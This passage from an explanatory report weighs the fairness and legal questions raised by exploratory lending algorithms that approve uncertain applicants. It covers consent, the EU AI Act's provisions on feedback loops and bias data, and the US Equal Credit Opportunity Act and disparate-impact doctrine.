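Lee and colleagues argue that a lender should not penalise people for its own lack of data, particularly when past exclusion caused that lack. They propose making exploratory loans more likely when predictions are more uncertain. In their view this is "meaningfully different from affirmative action", because the rule responds to uncertainty and does not favour any group as such.

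A rule based on uncertainty differs from one based on group membership. It would also help a majority applicant with an unusual history, such as someone who has just arrived from abroad, but not a minority applicant whose type the lender knows well. If conditions are stable, the advantage also ends by itself, as it did for the optimistic lender after about 350 loans.

But that lender also shows the weakness of the argument. It rated both applicants the same but lent only to the minority applicant because it had fewer records for that group. If a lender makes separate estimates for each group, the interval's width depends on group membership, and the rule works like a preference for the smaller group. If the lender had to choose between the two applicants, favouring the minority applicant would also break merit-based fairness, which allows this only if that applicant's expected reward is truly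 higher.

Removing group membership from the model weakens the link but does not eliminate it. In Li and colleagues' hiring study, the exploring algorithm favoured Black and Hispanic applicants more than the recruiters did, even without data on race, ethnicity or gender. Under drift, the advantage may never end. In the earlier example with steady drift, the minority's lowest possible error was about twice the majority's, so a bonus proportional to the error would stay about twice as large for the minority.

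A defender of exploration can answer that a lender that doesn't explore also treats similar applicants differently. With too little data, it can underrate one of two equally good applicants and refuse only that one. Exploration makes such errors rarer over time, which is a good reason to explore, but it does not show that the rule is neutral between groups.

A second objection concerns consent. Borrowers may not know that the lender expects to lose money on them and is lending to learn whether they repay. They did ask for the loan, so they are in a better position than a patient who unknowingly receives an experimental dose. A lender could tell them that the loan is a test, lend them less, or waive penalties on default. Each step moves some of the cost to the lender, which gains from the information.

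Consent cannot solve the problem when exploration endangers other people. In a bail system, exploring means releasing defendants whom the model rates as risky, and the victims of any new crime have not consented to that risk. Lee and colleagues accept that exploration may be unjustifiable or illegal in areas such as criminal justice, employment and essential financial services. They also cite research that found people's acceptance of a random procedure depends partly on how familiar it is, so a lottery could seem unfair even if every applicant had the same odds.

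If the lender randomises only among people it would otherwise refuse, as under Kilbertus and colleagues' semi-logistic policy, nobody loses a loan because of the randomisation unless the lender's funds are limited.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or select job applicants as high-risk. Under Article 15, as adopted in 2024, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any such feedback loop that remains.

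Perpetual underestimation fits this description, because a lender's refusals determine which records it learns from. An exploration floor could therefore count as a suitable measure, but Article 15 neither requires nor forbids random approvals. It is also unclear whether a model that staff refit every month "continues to learn" as the Act means it.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The rules for high-risk uses such as lending and hiring will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

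One reason for the delay is a lack of technical standards. The Act presumes that a system meeting an official European standard complies with the matching legal requirement. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management. Until the others are ready, a lender has little guidance on how much exploration or monitoring is enough.

The Omnibus also added *Article 4a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which exceptionally allows providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. These categories include ethnic origin and health but not sex or age, so a lender can compare men with women under ordinary data-protection rules.

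*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists the main safeguards. The permission applies only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate. The provider must limit re-use of the data, keep the data secure, and delete the data after correcting the bias. The permission also extends to other providers and to organisations that use AI systems. In January 2026, when the change was still a proposal, the EU's data-protection authorities had asked for strict limits, the National Law Review reported.

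This rule suits a single audit better than continuous monitoring. Under drift, a gap that a lender has closed can reopen, and the lender needs each new applicant's ethnicity to detect it. The lender could argue that bias detection never finishes, but regulators could reply that permanent collection is not "exceptional". Article 4a also concerns the use of data, and does not by itself allow a lender to give ethnic groups different chances of a loan.

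Lee and colleagues warn that random decisions can give two people with the same data different results, which might breach European non-discrimination law, depending on whom a court treats as a fair comparison. If a lottery gives every applicant below the threshold the same odds, it doesn't treat them differently by ethnicity or sex, so a discrimination claim looks weak. The claim would be much stronger if the odds differed by group.

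### American law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating on grounds including race, sex, national origin and age. Lee and colleagues note that American regulators have traditionally examined a model's inputs, an approach that works poorly when random exploration can give different answers for the same inputs.

Separate confidence intervals for each racial group use a forbidden input, and so would a Nash division of the testing, but a lottery with equal odds does not. An interval based on ordinary financial data is an intermediate case, because it can favour one group without using race.

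Such side effects may be unlawful under the doctrine of disparate impact, which holds that a neutral rule can be illegal if it harms one group disproportionately without sufficient justification. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, long recognised this doctrine for credit. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulation, proposed removing it. Without the doctrine, a rejected group would find it harder to challenge a lender whose neutral model had stopped learning about that group, and the lender would have less legal reason to look for the problem. Home loans are also covered by the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims in 2015.

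The same proposal covered special purpose credit programmes. These let a lender design credit for a disadvantaged class of people under a written plan, and could provide a legal basis for test loans to a group it has little data on. The Bureau proposed to bar for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. Whether such a lender can base a programme on race therefore depends on the version of Regulation B in force when it lends.

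Monitoring by group is difficult because Regulation B generally stops lenders from asking applicants about their race or sex, except for mortgages and a few other cases. Lenders often estimate race from surnames and addresses instead. Errors in these estimates mix the groups and usually make a gap look smaller than it is. If 20% of the people in each estimated group belong to the other, a true ten-point gap in repayment appears as six points. By the earlier formula for detecting change, the lender would need nearly three times as many outcomes to detect the gap.
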